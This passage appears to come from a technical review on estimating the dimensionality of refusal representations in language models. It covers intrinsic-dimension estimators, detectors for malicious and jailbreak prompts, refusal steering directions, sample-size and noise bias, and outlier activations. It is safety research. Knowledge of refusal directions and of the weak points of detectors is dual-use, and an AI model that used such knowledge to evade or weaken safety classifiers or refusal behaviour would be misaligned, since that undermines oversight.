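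Bhattarai and Alhanai tested four statistics as predictors of steerability, meaning how strongly a model shifts towards the desired answer as they add more of the mean difference to its activations. The best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the mean difference divided by the total variance of the two groups, which had a correlation with steerability of 0.69 to 0.82, depending on the model. Intrinsic dimension was the weakest, at 0.16 to 0.39. Its correlation was higher on the safety datasets alone, at 0.40 to 0.62, but negative in all six models on datasets about personality traits. With all the models combined, it dropped to 0.07 when they controlled for layer. They suspect that intrinsic dimension mostly tracks differences between layers.

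This is unsurprising geometrically, because steering uses the mean difference, which TwoNN leaves out. Bhattarai and Alhanai also built artificial activations with a known true direction. They held the structure of the data fixed and varied only the gap between the groups and the random draw. How well the mean difference recovered the true direction had a median correlation of 0.92 with the signal-to-noise ratio and 0.006 with intrinsic dimension.

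When r dominates, the uncentred stable rank of randomly paired differences depends mainly on the signal-to-noise ratio. It would therefore probably predict steering better than TwoNN does, even though it estimates the number of dimensions poorly.

### Detecting malicious prompts

Two studies use intrinsic dimension to detect malicious prompts, but they measure it over very different sets of points. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* (Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues, 2025), the points are the tokens within one prompt. Gride estimates the intrinsic dimension of this point cloud at each layer, and a linear classifier uses the resulting profile to label the prompt malicious or benign.

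Viswanathan and colleagues tested this on Llama 3 8B with prompts of 500 to 1,000 tokens from three collections, using up to 3,000 malicious and 3,000 benign prompts at a time. They compared it with two language models trained as safety classifiers, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, and with a linear classifier that uses the average uncertainty of next-token predictions at each layer.

| Collection | Intrinsic dimension | Prediction uncertainty | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma |
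|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 94% | 96% | 64% | 58% |
| Jailbreak | 92% | 65% | 53% | 52% |
| Attack | 90% | 98% | 80% | 67% |

The Jailbreak row is doubtful because a separate test on shorter prompts gave nearly the reverse of the main result. On that collection, intrinsic dimension reached only 59% to 68% accuracy, while prediction uncertainty reached 88% to 98%. On the other two collections, accuracy at 100 to 200 tokens was 79% and 89%.

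The comparison with the safety models is also uneven, because the linear classifiers were trained on examples from the same collections and the safety models were not. In the Attack collection, the benign examples come from the Pile, a general text corpus that includes scientific papers, so a classifier could score well there by distinguishing jailbreak prompts from ordinary documents.

In other experiments in the study, prompts that were harder for the model to predict had a higher intrinsic dimension, and shuffling a prompt's tokens raised it further. Malicious prompts may therefore stand out in the profile because they are unusual text. The model also appears to be the pre-trained Llama 3 8B rather than the chat version, in which case it had little or no refusal training.

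The choice of points affects the estimates. According to Viswanathan and colleagues, the tokens of one prompt typically have an intrinsic dimension of around 10, and the final tokens of many different prompts have a dimension of around 40. In earlier work that also used the final tokens of many prompts, shuffling lowered the estimate.

*CurvaLID* (Yung, Huang and colleagues, 2025) treats each whole prompt as a point. The vectors come from a small separate network trained to tell four benign datasets apart, not from the chat model that the prompts target. The method estimates each prompt's local dimension from the average distance to its nearest neighbours and the distance to the farthest of these. It then trains a classifier on this estimate and a measure of curvature based on the angle between the vectors of consecutive words.

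The classifier was 99.2% accurate on 1,200 benign and 1,319 adversarial prompts, catching every adversarial prompt and passing 98.4% of the benign ones. The average local dimension was 19.5 for adversarial prompts and 3.5 for benign ones. The published formula includes an extra factor equal to the number of neighbours, which would inflate both figures, so the difference between them is more informative than their absolute values. That difference could arise simply because the network learned to arrange four kinds of benign prompt neatly and had never seen the adversarial ones. The figures describe the detector's own network and do not measure refusal in a chat model.

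Yung and colleagues also tried treating tokens as points, without success. The local dimension averaged around 10 for most of the datasets, both benign and adversarial, because the nearest neighbours of most words were punctuation and common words like "the". A single estimate for each prompt's whole token cloud mainly tracked the prompt's length (correlation 0.92). Length could therefore have helped the classifiers of Viswanathan and colleagues, but it is unlikely to explain most of their result. Among prompts of 400 to 500 tokens, where length varies little, classification by intrinsic dimension was still 91% accurate on the Malicious collection and 88% on Attack.

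### Clusters in two-dimensional plots

In *Refusal Behavior in Large Language Models*, Hildebrandt, Maier and colleagues (2025) argue that refusal is nonlinear and multidimensional. They recorded last-token activations for harmful and harmless instructions in six small models from the Llama, Qwen and Bloom families, the largest with about three billion parameters. They reduced the dimensionality of the activations at each layer with PCA and two nonlinear methods, t-SNE and UMAP. To measure how well the two kinds of instruction separate, they used a score that is 0 for complete overlap and about −1 for very clear clusters.

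| Method | Best score in each model, range over six models |
|---|---|
| PCA | −0.40 to −0.51 |
| t-SNE | −0.60 to −0.73 |
| UMAP | −0.65 to −0.89 |

The nonlinear methods separated the two groups more clearly in every model. In some layers, the harmful instructions also split into smaller clusters. Hildebrandt and colleagues interpret these clusters as possible finer features of refusal.

Users of t-SNE or UMAP choose the number of output dimensions, usually two, so the resulting plots do not estimate the data's intrinsic dimension. Both methods arrange the points so that close neighbours stay close. With two output dimensions, data with one intrinsic dimension and data with fifty both produce a flat plot. The number of clusters does not measure dimension either, since ten clusters can lie along a single line.

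The better scores are weak evidence of nonlinearity too, because they appear to come from the reduced data. Both methods tend to group neighbours tightly, so they can turn two loose clusters into compact ones even if a flat boundary already separated them perfectly. PCA can instead understate the separation, since its top components can miss the refusal direction when activations vary more with topic than with refusal. A fairer test would train a linear and a nonlinear classifier on the full activations and compare their accuracy on new prompts.

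The separation may reflect the prompts' wording rather than refusal. The harmful and harmless instructions come from different datasets with different wording, and in the smaller Qwen model, PCA separated the groups best in the first of 24 layers. After one layer, the model has probably done little more than combine the words of the prompt. The smaller clusters could also reflect topic rather than refusal.

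The plots support the claim that harmful and harmless prompts tend to have different neighbours. When they do, a nearest-neighbour estimate of intrinsic dimension misses the refusal direction.

### Countable activations and dimension zero

Schulte and Rügamer raise the more basic objection that the intrinsic dimension of a language model's activations is exactly zero. A model has a finite vocabulary, so there are finitely many prompts of each length, and all possible prompts can be put in a single list. Each prompt and token position produces one activation, so the activations can be listed too. In the strict mathematical sense, any set that can be listed this way has dimension zero, however its points are arranged.

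The definition that the estimators target shows why. The dimension at a point is the limit of

ln(share of the data within distance ε) / ln ε

as ε shrinks to zero. On a line the share is proportional to ε and the limit is 1, while on a surface it is proportional to ε² and the limit is 2. But suppose a particular prompt makes up 0.1% of all prompts. The share near its activation then never falls below 0.001, and the ratio is at most 1.5 when ε is 0.01, 0.5 when ε is a millionth, and 0.1 when ε is 10⁻³⁰.

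The layers of a network can stretch distances only by a limited factor, at least for inputs of bounded size, and a map with this property can never raise the true dimension. But published estimates tend to rise through the early layers. Schulte and Rügamer confirmed this rise for Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B, using the last-token activations of 10,000 Wikipedia passages. Estimates that were always too low by a consistent amount could not rise in this way, so they conclude that the estimates don't track the true dimension even in relative terms. This argument also applies to image models, whose inputs are not naturally discrete.

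They traced the rise in estimated dimension to activations moving apart in the early layers, where the distances to near and far neighbours grow by similar amounts. Suppose an activation's two nearest neighbours start at distances 1 and 2. The ratio of these distances is 2, and Hadfield's shortcut gives a dimension of 1. If both distances grow by 5, the ratio falls to 7/6 and the estimate rises to 4.5.

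Both arguments concern the limit as distance approaches zero, but the estimators always work at distances far from that limit. Facco and colleagues had already argued that this limit is often irrelevant. A simulated molecule with N atoms can in principle vary in 3N ways, but most of these movements are tiny, and a useful estimate counts only the large ones at the scale of interest.

The same reasoning explains how an estimate can rise between layers without any error. A ribbon 100 units long and 0.01 wide is two-dimensional, but points spaced about one unit apart along it look one-dimensional. If the next layer stretches the width to 100, the estimate rises to about 2, though the true dimension was already 2. So the estimates can still describe which directions are wide enough to matter at a given distance, but the objection rules out treating them as the number of coordinates that activations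 really have.

Schulte and Rügamer similarly suggest that nearest-neighbour estimates and the entropy of the centred spectrum, which is the logarithm of the entropy rank, both reflect how widely the variance spreads over straight directions. Their evidence is that the two quantities rose and fell across layers in much the same way in all three language models. They leave a formal link to future work. If the relationship holds for refusal, a neighbour estimate on refused prompts would largely repeat the entropy rank of the same prompts and could not serve as an independent check on the linear counts.

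## How sample size and noise change the count

Every spectrum in a refusal study comes from a limited set of prompts, usually a few dozen to a few thousand. Using too few prompts lowers most of the counts, while small variation spread over thousands of coordinates raises them. In the examples below, the first error lowers a participation ratio from 200 to 46, and the second raises one from 1 to 26.

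Much of the relevant theory comes from brain recordings, where noise is whatever changes between repeats of the same stimulus. A language model has almost no such noise, because running the same prompt twice gives the same activations apart from rounding. For refusal, noise means variation between prompts that is unrelated to whether the model refuses, such as differences in wording, length and topic.

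### Too few prompts lower the count

Centred data from 60 prompts can't give a count above 59, but the bias starts well below that ceiling. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, derived an approximation for the participation ratio:

1/(measured ratio) ≈ 1/(true ratio) + 1/(number of prompts) + 1/(number of neurons)

The true ratio is the value that unlimited data would give. The last term is there because electrodes pick up only some of the neurons in a brain region. Researchers studying a language model can record every coordinate, so the table omits that term.

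| True ratio | 60 prompts | 150 prompts | 500 prompts | 5,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 20 | 15 | 18 | 19 | 20 |
| 200 | 46 | 86 | 143 | 192 |
| 1,000 | 57 | 130 | 333 | 833 |

Small ratios barely move. Large ones mostly reflect the number of prompts, and 60 prompts can hardly distinguish 200 dimensions from 1,000.

The bias comes from comparing prompts with themselves. With one row per prompt, the participation ratio equals the squared average of the rows' squared lengths, divided by the average squared dot product over all pairs of rows. Suppose every row has length 1 and the true ratio is 200, so the squared dot product of two different prompts averages 1/200. Sixty prompts form 3,600 ordered pairs. The 60 pairs that match a prompt with itself each have a squared dot product of 1, so they add 60 to the sum. The other 3,540 pairs add only 17.7. The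 average is therefore 77.7/3,600, which gives a measured ratio of about 46 instead of 200.

The approximation assumes a large true ratio, uncentred data and rows of similar length. When row lengths vary, Chun and colleagues replace the number of prompts with an effective number, the participation ratio of the squared lengths. The earlier matrix, with 59 rows of length 1 and one of length 10, has an effective number of 2.5 prompts.

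Unequal sample sizes can also distort comparisons between groups. Maskey and colleagues compared 48 over-refusals with 75 harmful refusals. If both groups had a true ratio of 200, their measured ratios would be 39 and 55.

Small samples make the stable rank too low because they make the largest eigenvalue too big. The effect is slight when one direction dominates. In the earlier example, where r has a squared length of 100 and the prompts have a variance of 2 along each of 100 axes, using 60 prompts lowers the uncentred stable rank from 2.9 to about 2.8. Without r, it would fall from 100 to about 19. The small sample is therefore unlikely to explain the stable ranks of 1 to 3 that Labunets found with 60 prompts.

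### Small variation on many axes raises the count

Suppose activations have a variance of 100 along one axis, and every one of the 4,096 coordinates also carries a variance of 0.1 from irrelevant differences between prompts. On any single axis the noise is a thousandth of the main variance, but over all of them it adds up to 410, four times as much. The participation ratio is

(100 + 409.6)² / (100.1² + 4,095 × 0.1²) = 26

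The noise raises the stable rank from 1 to 5.1, the entropy rank from 1 to about 1,300, and the number of components needed to explain 95% of the variance from 1 to 3,842. The stable rank is the least sensitive to this kind of noise, and the variance threshold is the most sensitive.

More prompts would not correct the ratio of 26, which is already the value for unlimited data. With 60 prompts, the ratio would be about 18. Noise raises the count, while a small sample lowers it. These errors partly cancel, so a moderate count can result from both.

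Noise can also inflate nearest-neighbour estimates, because they rely on short distances, where noise matters most. Chun and colleagues generated curved data with a known local dimension and added independent noise to every coordinate. TwoNN greatly overestimated the dimension, while their own corrected participation ratio, applied to small neighbourhoods, came close to the true value.

### The noise edge

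Now suppose that 128 prompts contain nothing but noise, with 4,096 coordinates that vary independently and have a variance of 1 each. Every true eigenvalue is 1. The sample covariance matrix, however, has at most 128 nonzero eigenvalues, and they have to account for a total variance of about 4,096, so on average each is 32. For n prompts, p coordinates and noise of variance σ², the Marchenko-Pastur law of random matrix theory says that the nonzero eigenvalues fall between

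σ²(1 − √(p/n))² and σ²(1 + √(p/n))²

when n and p are both large. Here p/n is 32, and the range runs from about 22 to 44. An eigenvalue of 44 looks like a strong component next to a true variance of 1, but pure noise is enough to produce it.

A real component can also disappear into this range. Suppose one direction has extra variance θ on top of the noise. Its eigenvalue rises above the edge only if

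θ > σ²√(p/n)

which is 5.7 in this example. According to *Optimality and Sub-optimality of PCA I* (2018), Baik, Ben Arous and Péché discovered this sharp transition, and below it the top eigenvalue gives no information about whether the component exists. The direction is lost as well. *Sparse PCA via Covariance Thresholding* (2013) notes that below the threshold the first sample component becomes perpendicular to the true one as the data matrix grows.

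Even above the threshold, the sample component can point well away from the true direction. With σ² = 1 and c = p/n, a formula in *A Guide for Sparse PCA* gives

squared cosine = (θ² − c) / (θ² + cθ)

The next table applies this to refusal, assuming 64 harmful and 64 harmless prompts with their activations pooled and centred. A refusal direction r then adds a quarter of its squared length to the variance along its axis. The last column shows how well the difference in means recovers r from the same prompts.

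| Squared length of r | Extra variance θ | Largest sample eigenvalue | Cosine of first component with r | Cosine of difference in means with r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 44 | 0 | 0.37 |
| 40 | 10 | 46 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| 120 | 30 | 64 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| 400 | 100 | 133 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

The difference in means has no threshold because it uses the labels, whereas PCA has to find the direction without them. The error in the difference in means has a squared length of 4,096/64 = 64 for each class, or 128 in total, and the estimate improves steadily as r gets longer.

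A spectrum computed from 128 prompts could show no trace of a weak second refusal direction, so a low count doesn't rule one out. Researchers have labels for harmful and harmless prompts, so they can estimate the main refusal direction even from a small sample. They usually have no labels for a second or third direction and must find it as a component of the remaining variation, which works only if the direction is strong enough to stand out from the noise.

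*Covariance Matrix Estimation for the Cryo-EM Heterogeneity Problem* (2013), a study of methods for reconstructing molecules from microscope images, reports a simulation with 800 dimensions, 4,000 samples and three real components. The weakest component was below the detection threshold, and its eigenvalue stayed within the range of the noise. Counting only the eigenvalues above that range would have given two components.

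Larger samples lower the detection threshold slowly. Detecting a component whose extra variance equals the noise variance takes more than 4,096 prompts in 4,096 dimensions. *Optimality and Sub-optimality of PCA I* finds that PCA's threshold is the best possible for Gaussian data under natural assumptions about the direction. Knowing more about the direction can help. If it involves only a few coordinates, for example, setting the small entries of the covariance matrix to zero removes much of the noise and keeps most of the signal.

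*Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models* (2026) compares language model activations with the Marchenko-Pastur range and interprets eigenvalues beyond it as structured, task-relevant directions. Here too, a strong topic axis would pass the test as easily as a refusal axis. The formula also assumes that noise is independent and has equal variance on every coordinate, which isn't true of real activations. *A new approach for estimating the number of spikes* (2026) relaxes the equal-variance assumption by estimating the edge of the range from the data. Its component count is provably correct in the limit of large matrices when noise variance differs between coordinates, and also when the coordinates' noise is correlated in one regular pattern.

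### Spurious dimensions in stacks of directions

Averaging over prompts leaves some error in each estimated direction, and this error can make a stack of directions look high-dimensional. Suppose 55 categories of harm share the same true refusal direction r, with squared length 100. A researcher estimates r separately for each category from 10 harmful and 10 harmless prompts. Within each class, the variance across prompts totals 400 over all coordinates and is spread over many axes.

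The error in a class mean then has an expected squared length of 400/10 = 40, and the error in a difference of two means has 80. An estimated direction has a squared length of about 180, of which only 100 comes from r. The errors point in unrelated directions, so the first component of the uncentred stack holds

(55 × 100 + 80) / (55 × 180) = 56%

of the total, and the other 54 components share the rest equally.

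If all the categories use the same 10 harmless prompts, the harmless error of 40 is identical in every row and adds to the first component:

(55 × 140 + 40) / (55 × 180) = 78%

| Measure | Separate harmless prompts | Shared harmless prompts | Without error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First component's share | 56% | 78% | 100% |
| Stable rank | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1 |
| Participation ratio | 3.1 | 1.6 | 1 |
| Entropy rank | 11 | 4.0 | 1 |
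| Count at 95% | 49 | 43 | 1 |

A researcher could therefore report 43 dimensions when there is only one true direction. Sharing the harmless prompts makes the stack appear to have fewer dimensions, but partly because the error is shared too. The first component then points along r plus the shared error, and its cosine with r is only about 0.85.

Joad and colleagues measured the size of this error in Gemma 2 9B. They repeatedly drew 32 prompts that the model should refuse and 32 harmless ones, computed a direction from each draw, and compared the directions within each category. The average cosine similarity between directions was 0.975 to 0.990 for single categories and 0.956 for a mixture of five. Some of these figures are a little too high because draws from the smallest categories overlapped. Those categories had at most 50 prompts that the model should refuse, so any two draws of 32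 shared at least 14.

A second test avoids the overlap. They computed a reference direction from 11,872 harmful prompts that the model refused and 8,048 harmless ones that it answered, then compared it with directions from 100 small, non-overlapping samples, each with 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts. The average cosine was 0.96 and the lowest was 0.90. If the errors are independent, two small-sample estimates should have a cosine of about 0.96² = 0.92 with each other, and they found this value in a separate split-half analysis.

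Given these figures, sampling error does not explain why the eleven category directions differ from one another, with cosines typically between 0.4 and 0.6. Dividing the observed cosine by the typical within-category cosine roughly corrects for this error, and raises a cosine of 0.5 to only 0.51. The correction would hardly change the participation ratio of 3.1 given earlier for a stack of this kind. Estimating the directions from up to 128 prompts instead of 32 also made little difference to steering, with refusal rates on both harmful and harmless prompts changing by at most four percentage points.

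Smaller samples would be a bigger problem. At 32 prompts per class, a cosine of 0.92 between estimates implies an error whose squared length is 9% of that of r. At 10 per class, the figure would be about 28%, and 55 estimates of one direction with a shared harmless baseline would need about 30 components to reach 95%. The 55 probes of Shah and colleagues, each trained on ten prompts of each kind, needed only one component. Independent errors would have raised this count, so they cannot explain why it was so low. The comparison is loose, however, because Shah and colleagues used a different model and trained probes instead of averaging activations.

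### Correcting for the number of prompts

Chun and colleagues remove most of the sample-size bias by leaving out the pairs in which a prompt is paired with itself. In the 60-prompt example, the remaining 3,540 pairs have an average squared dot product of 1/200, and the reciprocal, 200, is the true ratio. Centring makes the calculation longer because subtracting the sample mean makes every row depend on every prompt. The full estimator therefore averages products over up to four different prompts at a time.

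The first test of the corrected estimate used artificial data with 50 true dimensions and added noise. With 200 inputs and 100 neurons, the paper's approximation implies an uncorrected ratio of about 29 even before the noise. The corrected estimate stayed close to 50 over wide ranges of inputs and neurons, with a small bias when either number was very low. On four sets of brain recordings from mice, macaques and humans, where the true value is unknown, the corrected estimate changed least as data were discarded.

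In the test closest to refusal, Chun and colleagues used a pre-trained Llama 3 model whose activations have 4,096 coordinates. They took the last-token activations for 483 sentences in each of nine languages and recomputed the participation ratio on random subsets. The uncorrected ratio depended strongly on the number of sentences, while the corrected one barely did. With a tenth of the sentences, the uncorrected ratio was far too low, but its profile across layers was still roughly right, rising towards the middle and then falling. A refusal study with few prompts may therefore be able to compare layers even if its counts are too low. The corrected profile also showed finer differences between layers that the uncorrected one had flattened.

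Chun and colleagues correct the ratio by using unbiased estimates of its numerator and denominator, but the resulting ratio still has a small bias. Their approximations also imply that the corrected ratio varies more from sample to sample than the uncorrected one.

The correction also assumes researchers draw prompts independently from the population they care about. Safety benchmarks often contain several versions of the same request. Suppose a set of 120 prompts consists of 60 requests, each in two nearly identical wordings, and the true ratio is again 200. The correction removes each prompt's match with itself but not its match with the other wording, so the corrected ratio would be about 75. Uneven coverage is easier to handle. Chun and colleagues suggest weighting each item in inverse proportion to how common its category is in the sample, which could stop one heavily represented type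 of harm from dominating the result.

A simpler check is to plot the count against the number of prompts. If it levels off, the sample is probably large enough. If it is still rising at the full sample size, the reported value is only a lower bound for that population. For the participation ratio, a more precise check is to plot its reciprocal against the reciprocal of the number of prompts. Under the approximation, the points should fall on a straight line that meets the vertical axis at the reciprocal of the true ratio. The values of 46 at 60 prompts and 143 at 500 lie on a line that meets the axis at 0.005, which corresponds to a true ratio of 200. Extrapolating to unlimited prompts does not remove noise, however, so this method would return 26, not 1, for the noisy one-dimensional example.

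### Split halves and repeat trials

Removing the noise requires two measurements of the same signal with independent noise. Multiplying one by the other cancels the noise on average, whereas multiplying a measurement by itself squares the noise.

Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, applied this idea to eight transformers with the GPT-2 small architecture, trained from different random starts. For each layer, Oskin built a table whose rows each held one token's average activation over many contexts. Averaging over a finite number of contexts leaves noise on all 768 coordinates, which inflates the participation ratio. The variance behind this noise differed by a factor of 700 between the eight models and tended to be higher in the better ones, so it could have produced a false difference in their participation ratios.

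To test the effect of noise, Oskin split the contexts into two halves, built a table from each and computed the covariance between the two tables. Every model's participation ratio changed by less than one unit. The ratios averaged 98 to 107 over the first five layers in the five models that trained successfully and 30 to 46 in the three that did not, so noise had almost no effect on this comparison. Splitting the contexts doesn't change the number of tokens, however, so any downward bias from having too few rows would remain.

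Chun and colleagues combine both corrections. They record the response to each stimulus twice, take one factor of each product from each trial, and still leave out products that pair a stimulus with itself. Two trials are enough if their noise is independent. Noise that persists across trials, such as slow drift in the recording equipment, does not cancel.

Paraphrases could replace repeat trials, which are useless for this purpose in a language model because the same prompt produces the same activation each time. Researchers would write each request in two ways, put the activations from each version in a separate matrix, and compute the covariance between the two matrices. In the example with one axis of variance 100 and a variance of 0.1 on every coordinate, this would lower the expected participation ratio from 26 to 1, provided that the small variation comes only from wording. Nobody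 appears to have tried this suggestion on refusal.

Paraphrasing would also leave differences in topic in the data, just as persistent noise remains in a brain recording, because two versions of a request for help with fraud are both about fraud. The count would then include everything that depends on a request's content, not just refusal. Pairing each version with a harmless prompt on the same topic would remove some of the variation unrelated to refusal.

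### Permuted data and held-out prompts

Researchers can also estimate how large the eigenvalues would be by chance. John Horn proposed parallel analysis for this in 1965, and *Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA* (2017) describes the version that is now common. It shuffles the entries of each column of the data matrix separately, which preserves each coordinate's variance but removes the relationships between coordinates. The researcher keeps the first component if its singular value is larger than the first singular value of the shuffled matrices, then tests the second component against their second singular value, and continues until a component fails. *Deterministic parallel analysis* (2017) gives a default of 19 shuffles, and the real value must exceed the corresponding value from every shuffle. Under pure noise, the first component would pass about one time in 20.

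In a small sample, a large first component can be weak evidence for one main direction. For the four activations from the start, (2, 2), (−2, −2), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), the first component explains 80% of the variance. Of the 24 ways to pair the first coordinates with the second ones, 10 give a first component that explains at least that much. Parallel analysis would almost certainly keep no components.

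A very strong component can hide weaker ones from this test, a problem known as shadowing. In data with 128 prompts, 4,096 coordinates and unit noise, adding a component with a variance of 40,960 spread evenly over the coordinates raises each coordinate's variance from 1 to 11. Shuffling turns the added variance into noise, which raises the edge for the shuffled data from 44 to 487. A second component with an extra variance of 100 would have a sample eigenvalue of about 133. This is well above the real noise edge of 44 but below 487, so the test would miss it. Existing versions of parallel analysis are sensitive to large signals, according to *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Dimension under Heavy-Tailed and Mixed-Signals* (2026). One remedy is to remove each component after finding it, before repeating the comparison on the remainder.

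Shuffling the values within each column can't test the refusal direction in an uncentred matrix of differences between harmful and harmless activations, because the direction is the mean of the rows and shuffling leaves that mean unchanged. Researchers could instead shuffle the prompts' labels and recompute the difference in means. With 64 prompts per class and unit-variance noise on each of 4,096 coordinates, random labels would give a difference about 11 units long, and a real refusal direction should give a clearly longer one.

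A more direct check on individual components is to find them on one set of prompts and measure the variance along them on a held-out set. In the pure-noise example, the first component has a variance of about 44 on the 128 prompts used to find it and 1 on held-out prompts. With a real component of extra variance 10, the figures are 46 and 2.6. With an extra variance of 100, they are 133 and about 76. The first two cases differ little on the original prompts but clearly on the held-out ones.

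New prompts from the same collection share its quirks, though. Joad and colleagues compared directions from their large training pool with one computed from XSTest, a benchmark that mixes unsafe requests with safe ones that look dangerous. The average cosine for harmful refusals was 0.70, well below the 0.96 they found within the pool. *RAS* (2026), which proposes a safety score based on refusal directions, found better agreement in another test. It rebuilt the direction at each layer from five prompt sets, and the versions remained strongly aligned.

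Over-refusal directions transferred much less well. Repeated estimates within the training data had an average cosine of 0.77, so the direction was fairly reproducible there. But the average cosine between directions from the training pool and one from XSTest was only about 0.15. The XSTest direction used just 23 mistakenly refused prompts, which adds some error, but probably not enough to reduce the cosine that far. The two collections seem to contain different kinds of over-refusal, and a larger sample from either one alone would not reveal the difference.

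## How unequal variance across activation axes changes the count

Transformer activations are anisotropic, meaning they vary far more along some axes than others and often share a large common mean. Most of the dimension measures weight each axis by its variance, so a single extreme coordinate can reduce a participation ratio from thousands to about 2. Rescaling the coordinates brings the ratio back to thousands, but neither value measures refusal.

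### Large means and outlier coordinates

A common measure of anisotropy is the average cosine similarity between randomly chosen activations. If activations in 4,096 dimensions had no preferred direction, their cosine similarities would average 0, with a standard deviation of about 0.016. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) recommends comparing observed values with this kind of baseline. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) reports averages of 0.821 for BERT and 0.997 for GPT-2.

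The average cosine between activations limits the uncentred stable rank, which is the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the largest one. If all activations have length 1, the eigenvalues add up to 1, and the largest is at least the squared length of the mean activation. In a large sample, that squared length equals the average cosine, so the stable rank is at most 1 divided by the average cosine. This limit is 1.2 for BERT and 1.003 for GPT-2, whatever the prompts are about.

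Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, traced the high cosines to a few "rogue dimensions". In layer 11 of XLNet, a 2019 language model, one of the 768 coordinates contributed 99.6% of the average cosine. Yet setting the rogue coordinates to zero in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet barely changed their predictions. Other researchers call these outlier dimensions, which are usually defined, according to *Exploring Anisotropy and Outliers in Multilingual Language Models* (2023), as coordinates whose values are consistently more than three or five times the standard deviation of all coordinates.

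*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a more extreme case, in which individual activations exceed 100 and are roughly 1,000 or more times the median for their token. In Llama 2 7B, these appear in two of the 4,096 coordinates, at the starting token and at the first full stop or line break. The largest averaged 2,557, with a standard deviation of 141. Setting them to zero cut the model's average accuracy on five tests from 69% to 37%, while replacing them with their averages changed almost nothing. Sun and colleagues conclude that the model uses them as constants.

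A nearly constant value can still dominate the variance. The two massive coordinates have standard deviations of 141 and 83, so their combined variance is about 26,800. If each of the other 4,094 coordinates has a standard deviation of 0.5, which is typical for this model, together they add only about 1,000. Even after centring, activations from these tokens would have 96% of their variance in two coordinates.

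Current models have massive activations too. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, found them in 20 of 24 open models, most of them without chat training. The largest values they list range from 122 in the smallest Qwen3.5 model to about 700,000 in Gemma 3 27B. In families that refusal studies often use, the values are 1,656 for Gemma 2 9B, 13,248 for Qwen2.5 7B and 245,760 for Gemma 3 4B. These differences alone could make raw dimension counts differ between the models.

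Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, found that one or two early steps add massive activations to the residual stream and a few late steps cancel them by adding the opposite values. In Qwen3 8B they appear in layer 7 of 36 and disappear in the last two layers, so the middle layers, where many refusal studies measure, contain them at full size. Changing how a model normalises its activations can suppress them without making it worse at predicting text. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) tested a different change, giving small models a separate, protected channel for their output, but the massive values reappeared inside it.

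### The tokens that supply the rows

Massive activations occur at few tokens, so their effect on a count depends on which tokens are in the matrix. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) analysed matrices with one row per token of a single prompt. It proved that the largest squared singular value is at least the squared length of the starting token's activation. If that activation is 100 times as long as each of 50 others, the first component holds at least 10,000/10,050 = 99.5% of the sum of squared singular values. In Llama 3 8B, the entropy of the spectrum fell to 0.02 after the massive activation appeared. When the researchers removed the feed-forward output that creates this activation, the entropy stayed between 0.4 and 0.5.

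Most refusal matrices instead have one row per prompt, taken from the last tokens of the chat template. This leaves out the starting token, but some models also have massive activations at line breaks, which many templates contain. The position of these activations can also depend on the rest of the prompt. *House of Cards* (2024) found that Mistral 7B has them at the starting token if the prompt begins with one, and otherwise at the first full stop.

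The choice of tokens may also explain a disagreement about Llama 3 8B. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), a study of how models represent words, found maximum activation values of only 30 to 40 in this model and needed hundreds of components to explain 50% to 90% of the variance. One or two components were enough in the middle layers of Qwen2.5 1.5B, where values reach about 8,000. The Llama result is consistent with that of Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues if *Model Internal Sleuthing* left out the starting token.

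Averaging over all the tokens in a prompt creates a different problem, because a coordinate with a very large value at the starting token then mostly measures prompt length. A value of 2,500 at that token adds 125 to the average of a 20-token prompt but only 50 to that of a 50-token prompt. If harmful prompts are longer than harmless ones on average, the difference in length also contributes to the refusal direction.

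### Two dimensions or 4,096

Suppose one coordinate has a variance of 10,000, the other 4,095 have a variance of 1, and none are correlated. The participation ratio is

(10,000 + 4,095)² / (10,000² + 4,095 × 1²) = 1.99

Standardising each coordinate (subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation) makes all the variances equal to 1 and raises the ratio to 4,096. These data contain no refusal direction, so neither number can describe one.

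Now suppose the data combine equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, and the two groups differ along one ordinary coordinate, so refusal occupies exactly one dimension. This difference adds 100 to that coordinate's variance. Suppose also that the outlier coordinate has a mean of 1,000.

| Treatment | Participation ratio | First component |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.01 | Common mean |
| Subtract the mean | 2.01 | Outlier coordinate |
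| Subtract the mean and drop the outlier coordinate | 1,231 | Refusal |
| Divide each activation by its length, then subtract the mean | about 1,230 | Refusal |
| Standardise every coordinate | 4,096 | None stands out |
| Subtract the mean and whiten by ordinary text | 1,232 | Refusal |

Whitening rescales the data so that ordinary text would have a variance of 1 in every direction. The example assumes that ordinary text has the same variances as these prompts, apart from the extra 100 for refusal.

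The untreated data give the count closest to the correct one, but only because the common mean happens to be a single direction. Three of the treatments rank refusal first, but their ratios exceed 1,000 because thousands of small, unrelated axes still contribute. Standardising removes the extra variance of both refusal and the outlier.

### What each treatment keeps and amplifies

Subtracting a common mean from every row preserves the differences between rows, but the result depends on which mean is used. In *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly*, Nakamura (2026) compared three chat models with their base versions, which have had no chat training. Each row of the matrix was the difference between the two versions' activations on one of 200 harmful prompts. When both versions used the same chat template, explaining 95% of the variance took 12 to 17 components, averaged across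 layers. Using the template only for the chat model raised the count to between 34 and 46.

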